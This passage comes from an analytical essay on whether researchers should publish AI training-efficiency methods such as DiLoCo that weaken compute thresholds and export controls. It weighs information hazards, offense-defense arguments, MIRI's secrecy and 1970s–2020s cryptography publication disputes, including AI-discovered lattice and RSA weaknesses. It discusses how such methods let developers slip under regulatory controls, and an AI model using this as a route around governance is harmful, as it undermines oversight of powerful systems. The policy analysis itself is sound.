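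In August 2026, the evaluation group METR looked for signs of such a change in public records. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* found a sharp rise in the discovery of software flaws. For instance, reported flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. But seven measures of algorithmic progress showed no clear change of pace. The one closest to efficiency research is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. AI systems were credited with five contributions to it, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress.

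METR found the flat trend surprising. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, with a simple model and very little computation. METR's records also stop in August and may already be out of date, so they are weak evidence about the next few years.

The most relevant discoveries may also go unpublished. METR thinks it quite plausible that AI companies are finding efficiency gains faster and not disclosing them. Google has said that its AlphaEvolve system cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and OpenAI has credited one of its models with helping to make text generation over 15% more efficient. Anthropic limits how much its public Fable 5 model will help with developing frontier models, including the infrastructure for distributed training. Leading laboratories can therefore use AI to rediscover a withheld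 method sooner than outsiders can, and regulators may not find out.

New methods will still take time to test, so some of the delay will remain. METR observes that progress is easy to measure mostly on problems whose answers take few resources to check. Checking a new training method requires a training run, and checking that it works at scale requires a large one. After DiLoCo's first tests on small models, 13 months passed before INTELLECT-1 showed that DiLoCo could train a much larger one. AI systems may soon propose such methods much faster than anyone can test them. Even so, a researcher who withholds a method in late 2026 should expect a shorter head start than withholding DiLoCo would have given in 2023, particularly over the companies with the most chips.

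## Do the risks of publishing such work outweigh the benefits?

Withholding a method helps only if somebody uses the extra time to make the world safer. Most arguments about whether to publish draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ideas of differential technological development, which concerns the order in which technologies arrive, and information hazards, which concern the harm that true information can do.

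### Which technology should come first?

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced differential technological development, the principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It doesn't require stopping any technology permanently. Bostrom later considered the possibility that every important technology will eventually arrive as long as research continues. Even then, as the forum post *Differential technological development* explains, influencing the timing can make sense. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example that if people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, the New World could have avoided massive pandemics.

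*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns the principle into advice for governments and research funders. It contrasts risk-increasing technologies with three kinds that reduce risk. Safety technologies, such as locking codes for nuclear weapons, modify the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as encryption designed to resist quantum computers, protect against the dangerous technology without changing it. Substitutes, such as solar power, offer similar benefits with less risk.

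Efficiency research makes nearly everything else in AI cheaper, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A method that lowers the cost of training a model to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Sandberg expects the principle to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict.

A method that speeds up danger and protection alike can still do harm. Suppose a dangerous ability will arrive at time T_d and the protection against it at a later time, T_p. People are exposed for

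gap = T_p − T_d

If publishing a method brings the danger forward by a months and the protection forward by b months, then

new gap = gap + a − b

Publishing shortens the exposure only if b is greater than a. By the calculation in the previous section, doubling efficiency brings later abilities forward by about seven and a half months if efficiency triples each year. If the protection is a safety technique that needs many expensive experiments, b might be about as large as a. If it is a law or a chip registry, b is close to zero, because cheaper training doesn't help a parliament work faster. b is negative if the method weakens a control that officials were counting on and now have to repair.

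For example, suppose a dangerous ability is 30 months away and a chip registry will take 36 months to set up, which leaves a gap of six months. If someone publishes a method that doubles efficiency, the gap grows to 13.5 months. If officials then need another six months to redesign the registry, the gap grows to 19.5 months.

Sandberg's history of attempts to restrict technologies suggests that efficiency research could also make AI harder to control. Bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail for "lightweight" technologies, which people can develop in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. Frontier AI needs visible infrastructure, but many people want it. Efficiency research gradually makes a given level of AI ability more lightweight. Other research that makes AI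 more capable may also bring dangers sooner, but it can leave the technology as easy to control as before.

### What kind of hazard is an efficiency paper?

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, and sometimes proof that something is possible is enough to create one. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to information that is already public.

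One efficiency paper can create risks through the data it releases, the idea it spreads and the attention it draws. The data are the code and settings. The idea is the finding that groups of chips can train for 500 steps without exchanging updates. A capable team can work out much of the rest from that, as Prime Intellect did when it reproduced DiLoCo within eight months. Announcing that a method makes compute thresholds obsolete draws attention to a weakness most developers had not been thinking about.

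Information can also help one side more than another. Bostrom suggests that the United States might have reason not to develop electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it depends on electronics more than its adversaries do. A country whose advantage lies in advanced chips has a similar reason to be wary of methods that make up for worse chips. DeepSeek's techniques for coping with slow links between chips, for example, are worth most to developers who can't buy fast links. A method that saves every developer the same share of computation doesn't have this effect.

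Authors may not foresee which side their work will help. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers translated it and used it to help design a stealth bomber.

Bostrom argues that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of the information are so much larger. Clumsy suppression can also backfire by showing an adversary what is valuable. He suggests that the best reason for uncompromising openness might itself be an information hazard, because scientists who allow convenient exceptions may damage fragile norms of truthful inquiry. But he expects scholars to be biased in favour of their own fields, and would bring in outsiders to help decide which research to promote.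 Efficiency researchers, whose careers depend on publishing, are badly placed to judge the risks of their own papers alone.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of this decision argued that attackers would get the technology anyway and that defenders needed to study it. They borrowed these arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the arguments hold for AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

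Shevlane and Dafoe's answer depends on who would have the knowledge without the paper, who can use it, and how easily defenders can use it for protection. For efficiency research, the "attackers" are developers who would use a method to avoid a legitimate control, and the "defenders" are the officials who run the control. The middle column of the table summarises their findings for software, and the last column applies the same questions to efficiency research.

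| Question | Flaw in software | Method that weakens a compute control |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it without the paper? | Quite likely, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Leading laboratories might, but developers who rely on papers could wait years |
| What else do they need? | Sometimes very little | Skilled engineers and many chips |
| Do the details help defenders? | Yes, because programmers need them to write a fix | Partly, because officials mainly need to know what the method makes possible |
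| How soon can defenders respond? | Often within weeks | After months or years of rule-making |
| How does the fix spread? | Often through automatic updates | Through separate decisions by each government |

Only the need for chips and engineers clearly favours publication. Someone who reads the DiLoCo paper still can't train a frontier model without a huge number of chips. The other answers favour caution, especially the slow response from governments. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Governments can change a legal definition more easily than landlords can change every lock, but three years passed between the DiLoCo paper and the US rule that counts linked data centres together.

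Publication most helps people who can apply a discovery but couldn't make it themselves, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone." For efficiency research, these are mostly the developers who learn from papers. A safety-minded author wants to help some of these developers and governments want to restrain others, but publication reaches both groups.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security. They also reject the excuse that another team would soon publish the same thing. They argue that a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is the right question for a conference or funder that can set a rule for everyone, but it is less helpful to a lone author, because withholding one paper doesn't stop others from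 publishing.

Their framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out scientific and economic benefits, so they present it as one input to a decision about publishing. It also leaves out structural risks, which *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes as subtle but harmful changes to the broader environment. Much of the damage that efficiency research does to governance is structural. A hundred start-ups that each train a capable model below the European threshold weaken that threshold, even if none of them attacks anyone or breaks a rule.

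### The case for holding back

Some of the firmest advocates of withholding come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The forum essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* opposes them and quotes them at length. Nate Soares of MIRI called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked people who do it for its own sake to stop. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its results internal by default and release them only by explicit decision, usually when it expected a specific safety benefit from the release.

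Other forum writers go further and want safety researchers to keep their ideas about AI private by default. Supporters argue that most people who read a public paper want to make AI more capable, and that even an ordinary idea can help them. Soares made an exception for AI progress that is a regrettable side effect of safety work. Research meant to make training cheaper would not qualify.

A commenter on the essay has a clever reply to people who say that a discovery is inevitable. If whoever builds advanced AI will find any correct and important method anyway, the author can stay quiet until someone else publishes it and then discuss it freely. The author would lose credit for the discovery, and people who would have used the method for good would have to wait, though not for long if others really are close to finding it.

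Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), makes a more strategic argument for holding back. If developers share their algorithms and code, they will have more similar abilities, and the race between them will be closer. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but a developer with a month's lead would fall behind somebody less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Bostrom considers this more important than any effect openness has on the overall speed of progress. He makes an exception for safety techniques, which he thinks developers should share unless doing so reveals too much else.

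Bostrom himself replies that if the critical stage is far off, whatever researchers publish now would have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little to tighten the final race. This argument was more reassuring in 2017 than it is now. For efficiency research, a better reply is that a leader whose advantage comes from its chips keeps that advantage when everyone adopts the same method, and may still be able to pause. Publishing does more damage to a leader whose advantage comes mainly from secret algorithms.

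*I Would Have Solved Alignment* replies that only researchers who already worry about AI risk will hold back on their own, whereas government rules bind everyone and an agreement between the leading laboratories binds at least the companies that sign it. If these researchers withdraw, the field slows slightly and fewer of the people in it care about safety. This is a good argument against leaving AI research altogether, but a much weaker one against withholding a particular paper, because a researcher can keep one result private and still publish others, advise governments and influence colleagues.

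### The case for publishing

Cheaper methods could help people outside the large companies study AI safety. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* warns that safety research gets worse when researchers lack computing power and access to the most advanced systems. Bostrom argues that outsiders may spend a larger share of their effort on safety than a company's staff would, because safety benefits everyone, whereas the company profits directly from better performance.

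But outsiders with better access can also make AI more effective, and Bostrom admits that at first glance the two effects may cancel out. The balance depends on the kind of efficiency research. University teams usually study models that others have trained, so compression helps them directly by letting them run larger open-weight models on the chips they already have. Low-communication training helps only teams that want to train a large model themselves on chips at several sites, which few safety projects need to do. The benefit to safety research is therefore a much better reason to publish a compression method than to publish a low-communication training method.

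Publication also exposes research to outside scrutiny. Bostrom argues that people can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, because they get more objective feedback about its abilities. Outsiders can correct this bias. Shevlane and Dafoe add that open research lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which they need to know to hold the laboratories accountable. Scrutiny has also improved the evidence on efficiency methods. When Prime Intellect repeated DiLoCo with a larger model, it found that exchanging updates only every 500 steps noticeably reduced quality, so a regulator who knew only the original result would have overestimated the method.

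One reply is that outsiders don't always need a company's technical secrets to scrutinize its safety. Bostrom distinguishes openness about algorithms and code from openness about capabilities, plans and goals, which helps governments and the public prepare. A company could report what its systems can do without explaining how it trained them so cheaply. But outsiders would find such reports hard to check, and Prime Intellect could not have found the weakness in DiLoCo without a description of the method.

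Unlike other efficiency methods, low-communication training also lets data owners contribute to a model without handing over their data. Kryś and colleagues point out that far more data is private than public, and that owners are reluctant to share private data such as conversations, sensor readings from cars and security-camera footage. A hospital, for instance, could train a copy of a model on its own patient records and send out only the changes to the weights. Countries could train a model together in the same way without moving data across borders. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training may do better than ordinary training in this area.

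This benefit has limits. Changes to the weights can reveal something about the records behind them, so hospitals would need additional protection. Federated learning, from which DiLoCo descends, already keeps data with its owner, so a new paper mainly adds the ability to train larger models. Access to so much new data would also make AI more capable in general, which Kryś and colleagues count as an advantage but an advocate of slower progress would not. The benefit is still a good reason to publish a method designed for a few dozen hospitals, but a poor reason to publish one whose main use is to train frontier models at several sites.

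Publishing an efficiency paper can also alert governments that a control is failing. Shevlane and Dafoe recognise the value of such warnings but point out that they are redundant if defenders already know about the problem. Now that the US rules count linked data centres together, for instance, regulators would learn little from another paper on low-communication training. A public warning can also create an attention hazard, because developers who want to avoid the control will read it too. An author who mainly wants to warn officials can often tell them directly.

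### Who benefits from secrecy, and from the controls?

Many people who work on decentralised training want to spread power more widely. Toth and Oprisa (2026) complain in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier." Elon Musk gave a related reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. He thought the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, but suggest that wider access could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power. The safety community has long disagreed about this. Krakovna (2016) noted the split in *Clopen AI* and called the fear of concentrated power justified.

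Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But he worries about a world where many independent groups hold very powerful technology and attacking is much easier than defending. The more groups there are, the more likely one of them is to do something catastrophic, deliberately or by accident.

He also doubts that open algorithms weaken those who own the most chips. Computing power and data largely decide who leads if everyone has the same methods.

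Secrecy, however, can favour the largest companies even more. Bostrom argues that if every group has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, a group's chance of success grows faster than its size. Suppose one group is four times as large as another and four times as likely to make any particular discovery. If success requires three discoveries and each group has to make them all, the larger group is 4³ = 64 times as likely to succeed. If two of the three are public, it is only four times as likely.

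The leading companies used to share a great deal. Chatham House says open approaches still seemed to be on the rise in 2017, when Google's engineers shared the Transformer. If the companies now keep their best efficiency methods private and safety-minded outsiders don't publish either, everyone else will fall further behind.

This objection is strong only if the leading companies already have the method. If they don't, withholding the paper holds them back along with everyone else, because they read public papers too. An outside author usually can't tell whether these companies have the method, so the objection weakens the argument for secrecy but doesn't settle the question.

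A more radical objection is that the controls may not deserve protection. Established interests have often restricted new technologies in the name of the public good. Sandberg's examples include margarine, which Canada banned from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. Bostrom warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. A handful of governments and companies control the supply of advanced chips, and most people in the world can't vote in elections for those governments. The American rule of November 2026 extends chip licensing to Brazil and Indonesia, among other countries. A researcher in São Paulo or Jakarta could reasonably see a method that needs fewer chips as a step toward independence.

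One reply is that the alternatives to governing AI through hardware may be less accountable. Bostrom observes that computing power is fairly widely distributed, can be bought, and can be controlled by governments to some extent. A secret algorithmic breakthrough could belong to a single company. People who would rather leave advanced AI to existing governments and the public than to one laboratory therefore have a reason to want AI progress to depend on hardware. Voters and legislators can also reform a control that officials misuse, but they may be unable to restore one that new methods have made useless.

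The objection is also stronger for some controls than for others. Export controls concentrate a lot of power in the government that licenses which countries may buy the best chips. California's law concentrates very little, because it mostly requires large developers to disclose their safety practices. Low-communication training barely affects export controls, but it makes reporting rules harder to enforce. Someone who opposes American control of the chip market therefore gains little by publishing such a method, and may weaken rules that would have made powerful companies more open. Better training algorithms, by contrast, weaken both export controls and reporting rules.

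### Interpretability research and systems papers

Safety researchers have had a similar argument about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Interpretability might one day reveal whether a model is deceiving its users, so its benefit for safety is direct. But people who understand a system better can also improve it. Induction heads, for example, are small parts of a model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text, and Anthropic's research on them helped inspire at least two papers on better model designs.

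*I Would Have Solved Alignment* presents both sides of this dispute. Soares supports interpretability research but wants it kept private if it could significantly advance AI capabilities. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, advise researchers to consider safer topics and think carefully about what they share with whom. The essay counters that building a safe general intelligence requires knowing how to build a general intelligence, so promising safety research will nearly always help capabilities too. Researchers who avoid this overlap may miss the only work that could make progress.

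MIRI's experience gives the essay some support. Its secrecy was meant to keep its way of thinking from spreading through the safety community to OpenAI and speeding up OpenAI's work. A participant in the secrecy later called it overly cautious, because there had not been enough evidence that this would happen. The commenter who recommended waiting for others to publish could not judge who was right without knowing MIRI's secrets, and preferred to decide case by case.

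A simple calculation also supports publishing interpretability research. Suppose ten people work on making AI more capable for every one who works on safety, and that safety progress would fall by half if the safety researchers stopped publishing. Even if their ideas were as useful for capabilities as everyone else's, they would be only one eleventh of the people producing such ideas, so capabilities would slow by about 9% at most. On average, then, secrecy slows safety much more than it slows capabilities. The calculation could be wrong if a few safety ideas turn out to be exceptionally useful for capabilities, which is what critics say about reinforcement learning from human feedback.

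This arithmetic doesn't support publishing a systems paper, such as one on low-communication training. Withholding it deprives safety researchers of a way to save money, but not of a finding about safety. A method that cuts everyone's costs equally speeds up safety and capabilities research by a similar proportion, so their relative speed stays about the same while legislators have less time. An interpretability finding can speed up safety research more than capabilities research. To justify a systems paper on safety grounds, its author needs some reason to expect the same of it, for instance that it lets independent researchers examine models they could not otherwise run.

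Authors can't easily test a training method for danger before they publish it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers base decisions about how openly to release a model on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, rather than ideology or commercial pressure. That makes sense for a finished model, because evaluators can measure what it does. But the effects of a training method depend on all the models that other people will later train with it.

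Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a whole line of research by what it is likely to lead to. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some people objected that the model was useless for disinformation because its text was hard to steer, but later models soon became easier to steer. DiLoCo's first test models were also far too small to worry a regulator, but by 2026 volunteers had used a method derived from DiLoCo to train a model 180 times the size of the largest test model.

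## What did the disputes over publishing cryptography show?

Cryptographers had a similar argument in the 1970s, when academics began to publish encryption methods that the US National Security Agency (NSA) might be unable to break. The NSA deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects US secret communications. Every good cipher made public weakened its ability to read foreign messages, much as published efficiency work can weaken AI governance.

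Until 1976, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. That year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to create one over an open line. Suppose Alice and Bob both use the public numbers 5 and 23. Alice picks a secret number, 6, divides 5^6 by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob picks 15, does the same with 5^15 and sends 19. Alice divides 19^6 by 23, Bob divides 8^15 by 23, and both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper who hears 5, 23, 8 and 19 has to work out one of the secret numbers. That is easy here, but nobody knew a practical way to do it with numbers hundreds of digits long.

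An internal NSA history, declassified in 2009, records that the agency had regarded this technique as classified. Mathematicians at the British signals agency GCHQ had found it by 1974 and kept it secret, but outsiders found it less than three years later. This is a rare measurement of how long withholding a discovery can delay it, though it comes from a single case.

### A warning, a secrecy order and two letters

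In 1977, several researchers were due to present cryptography papers at a symposium of the IEEE, a professional society for engineers. Joseph Meyer wrote to IEEE headquarters to warn that the talks might break the Arms Export Control Act, because the government counted some cryptography as a munition. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the agency's director, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

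Hellman remembered the possible penalty as about five years in jail. SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* reports that Stanford's lawyer thought applying the export rules to research was unconstitutional, but warned Hellman that only a court could settle the matter. The symposium went ahead. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would stand behind them, and the government took no action.

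George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, faced a more serious threat. In October 1977 his university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the Patent Office forbade him to explain its principles to anyone except federal agents, with a penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After widespread protests, the government lifted both orders within the year. Inman later told Congress that the law was sound but officials had applied it carelessly, and the NSA began requiring a board of its most senior staff to approve any new order.

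The law behind these orders, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, covers only patent applications, so the NSA could not use it against researchers who published without seeking a patent. Research funding offered another form of influence. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research, about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. With Adi Shamir, they had invented RSA, the other main public-key system. The NSA believed that publishing their likely results would seriously harm national security, and it proposed that the two men discuss having the NSA fund the work instead. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) points out that taking over all funding for cryptography research would have let the NSA conduct a secrecy review of every proposal.

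The NSF funded both men and at first wanted up to 60 days to review any potentially classifiable results before publication. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated a new version. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment.

### Forty-six papers

The Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education formed in 1980, tried to replace these confrontations with a procedure. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered making authors submit every cryptography paper to the NSA but decided against it. None of them had sought a security clearance for the task, so they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more willingly with a voluntary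 scheme.

Under the plan they proposed in 1981, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would promptly return each manuscript with any changes it wanted and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal had to comply. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent opposing any restraint. He doubted that anybody could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory.

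By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two. Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. The scheme was still in effect in 1996, and Davida's fear of compulsion had not come true. The National Research Council found that year that the NSA had requested only a few changes and that the scheme had apparently had no lasting chilling effect on research.

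These results show that voluntary review can impose a small, tolerable burden, but they don't show that it catches dangerous papers. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough, would slip through, especially since journals were reviewing the same manuscripts at the same time. A short record is weak evidence about such rare events. If one paper in 200 were a blockbuster, a batch of 46 would have a 79% chance (0.995^46) of containing none. An author could also choose not to submit a result that the NSA would strongly object to.

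The scheme also had unusually favourable conditions. According to Wallerstein, the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency used cryptography every day and understood it well. By contrast, each of the largest machine-learning conferences receives more than ten thousand submissions a year, and the people who know most about training large models work for the companies that a regulator would oversee.

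One of the NSA's worries does closely match a problem in AI governance. In 1982 some of the agency's encoding machines dated from shortly after the Second World War, and it was designing codes to last until 2030. It worried that publishing better theory could shorten the useful life of equipment that was expensive to replace. Better training methods can likewise shorten the useful life of a fixed compute threshold.

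### Code in court

Export rules lasted longer than the arguments over journals. In the mid-1990s, most encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits was still on the State Department's list of munitions, and American companies needed a licence to export it. Without one, they could sell only weak encryption abroad. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tried a million a second would get through them all in 13 days.

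Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his cipher, Snuffle. In 1993 William Robinson, who directed the State Department's export licensing office, advised him to submit even an article for a ruling if it concerned software that used Snuffle. The department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which had computer code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. All three sued, arguing that the export rules violated the constitutional right to free speech.

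| Plaintiff | Trial court | Appeal court | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Code is speech, and the licensing system was unconstitutional (1996 and 1997) | Agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, then withdrew its ruling to hear the case again | Dismissed in 2003, because he no longer faced a real threat of prosecution |
| Karn | The rules were constitutional even if code is speech (1996) | Sent the case back because the rules had changed (1997) | Lapsed after new rules allowed the export |
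| Junger | Code mostly performs a function, so the rules were valid (1998) | Code is speech, and the trial court should reconsider under the new rules (2000) | No ruling on the new rules |

The judges disagreed about what the government was restricting. In Bernstein's case, the courts treated the licensing system as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules, and this one gave officials wide discretion without firm deadlines or proper review by a judge. Karn's judge thought the government was restricting what the disk could do rather than the ideas on it, and deferred to officials on national security. The court that heard Junger's appeal held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas, but that the government's security interests could still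 justify some restrictions.

The government relaxed its rules while the cases were under way. At the end of 1996, it moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In January 2000, it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, and let people post publicly available source code if they notified the government. Online commerce depended on strong encryption by then, and American software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign rivals.

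These changes gave the plaintiffs most of what they wanted. American courts decide only live disputes, and little was left to dispute, so no case reached a final decision in the Supreme Court. Researchers today can cite the surviving appeals court ruling that code is speech, but no court has settled how dangerous code must be before the government can stop its publication.

### What export law leaves alone

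A paper on efficient training has broader protection than Bernstein won. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to technology or software that is already published, meaning that anyone can obtain it and pass it on. Posting a paper on a public website or presenting it at an open conference counts as publication. Submitting a manuscript to a journal is also exempt if the author intends it to become public.

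The regulations also exclude fundamental research. This is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, provided they have not agreed to keep the results secret for commercial or national-security reasons. The exclusion matters before publication, such as when a professor discusses unfinished results with foreign students. Encryption is a partial exception, since some published encryption code still requires a notice to the government.

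These protections came partly out of disputes in the early 1980s. In 1980 the Commerce Department used export rules to keep foreign scientists out of a computer technology conference in California, but it later relented and imposed conditions instead. The National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would hold back science and eventually weaken American security. Three years later, President Reagan adopted the policy that the government should classify any fundamental research it has to control and leave the rest unrestricted as far as possible.

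The researcher with a new low-communication method can therefore usually publish the paper and its code without a licence, even if some readers will use the method on chips that American companies could not legally sell them. But a company that keeps the same method secret and sends the details privately to a foreign developer may need a licence. Treating publication more leniently than private disclosure made sense for a policy meant to protect open science, but it fits chip export controls badly. Officials can refuse to license a thousand chips, but they have no say over a paper that lets a thousand chips already abroad do the work of two thousand.

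Congress or the Commerce Department could narrow the exemption, but any attempt to license papers would bring back the constitutional question the courts left open in 2000. A paper of prose and equations would have a stronger claim to protection than Bernstein's software, since even the State Department had allowed Karn's book to be exported.

### One attack published, another kept secret

In late 2026, AI systems revived the dispute. The new discoveries were mostly ways to attack messages, whereas Diffie, Hellman and Rivest had invented ways to protect them.

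On 16 November, Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers a set of results that its unreleased Claude models had found about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattices are the basis of a leading kind of post-quantum cryptography, meant to withstand the quantum computers that could one day break RSA and Diffie–Hellman. In a typical lattice problem, an attacker knows A and b and has to find the secret s in

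b = As + e

where A is a large table of numbers and e is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would give the answer. Structured lattices build A from a repeating pattern, which makes keys shorter but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

Anthropic published the results on 30 November. An outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, released its evaluation the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The most important result is a quantum attack on some structured lattices whose running time grows as

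n^(O(log n))

where n is the size of each structured part and the number of parts stays fixed. This grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, then n = 256 would give 2^64 operations instead of 2^256. But the O hides a multiplier in the exponent. CIRG calculated that breaking even the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is much worse than older attacks that are themselves impractical. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding parts, so slower growth in n does not directly weaken them.

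Publication still helped defenders plan, and attackers gained nothing they could use yet. The panel expected the attack to improve, so it advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine systems based on different mathematics. Other results in the set strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may be open to fewer attacks. The panel also asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how extensively their models had tested them, because failed attacks are evidence that a system is safe.

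Anthropic and OpenAI treated another set of discoveries very differently. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once, citing AI companies' discoveries about systems in current use. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the notice and Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince had received a briefing he could not fully describe and told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, a relative of Diffie and Hellman's method.

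Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics and reported them to the government. The companies are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

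The two decisions are consistent. The lattice attack is too slow to hurt anyone at present, so publishing it carried little risk. The undisclosed weaknesses affect systems that people are using now, and a replacement already exists, so secrecy gives organisations more time to install it. Secrecy can't last indefinitely, since two companies found weaknesses separately, though they have not said whether they found the same ones.

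When research is secret, outsiders have to trust the people who hold it. American cryptographers were in this position in the 1970s with the Data Encryption Standard, a government-approved cipher that IBM had designed. The final version had 56-bit keys, down from 128 in IBM's original, and many people suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher or added a hidden way in. The shorter key did weaken it. But the National Research Council found that some of the NSA's other suggestions appear to have strengthened it against an attack that few outsiders knew about. The public had no way to tell that the agency had used secret knowledge to protect them.

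The US government may now want more control. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who describe proposals that go much further than the 1981 scheme. Under these proposals, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see any significant code-breaking results first, and commercial users would find it harder to search for weaknesses with AI. The sources also said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

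OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported the government's right to decide. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot. One of the sources told Reuters that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures apply to cryptography, the pause has already used up most of the American lead. The other source warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

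Still, the NSA could now halt much of the work by contacting three companies, which was not possible in 1977. Public-key cryptography took talent but no special equipment, so no agency could have asked everyone able to work on it to stop. The recent discoveries came from unreleased models at companies with huge clusters. Efficiency research threatens this advantage too, because it lets more organisations train a model that can find the same weaknesses.

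### Does efficient training protect anyone?

Advocates of open publication can point out that, despite the NSA's fears, strong encryption became a routine protection for bank payments, medical records and private messages. Some of this was foreseeable. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with business data, and that too much secrecy about cryptography could leave companies without a defence.

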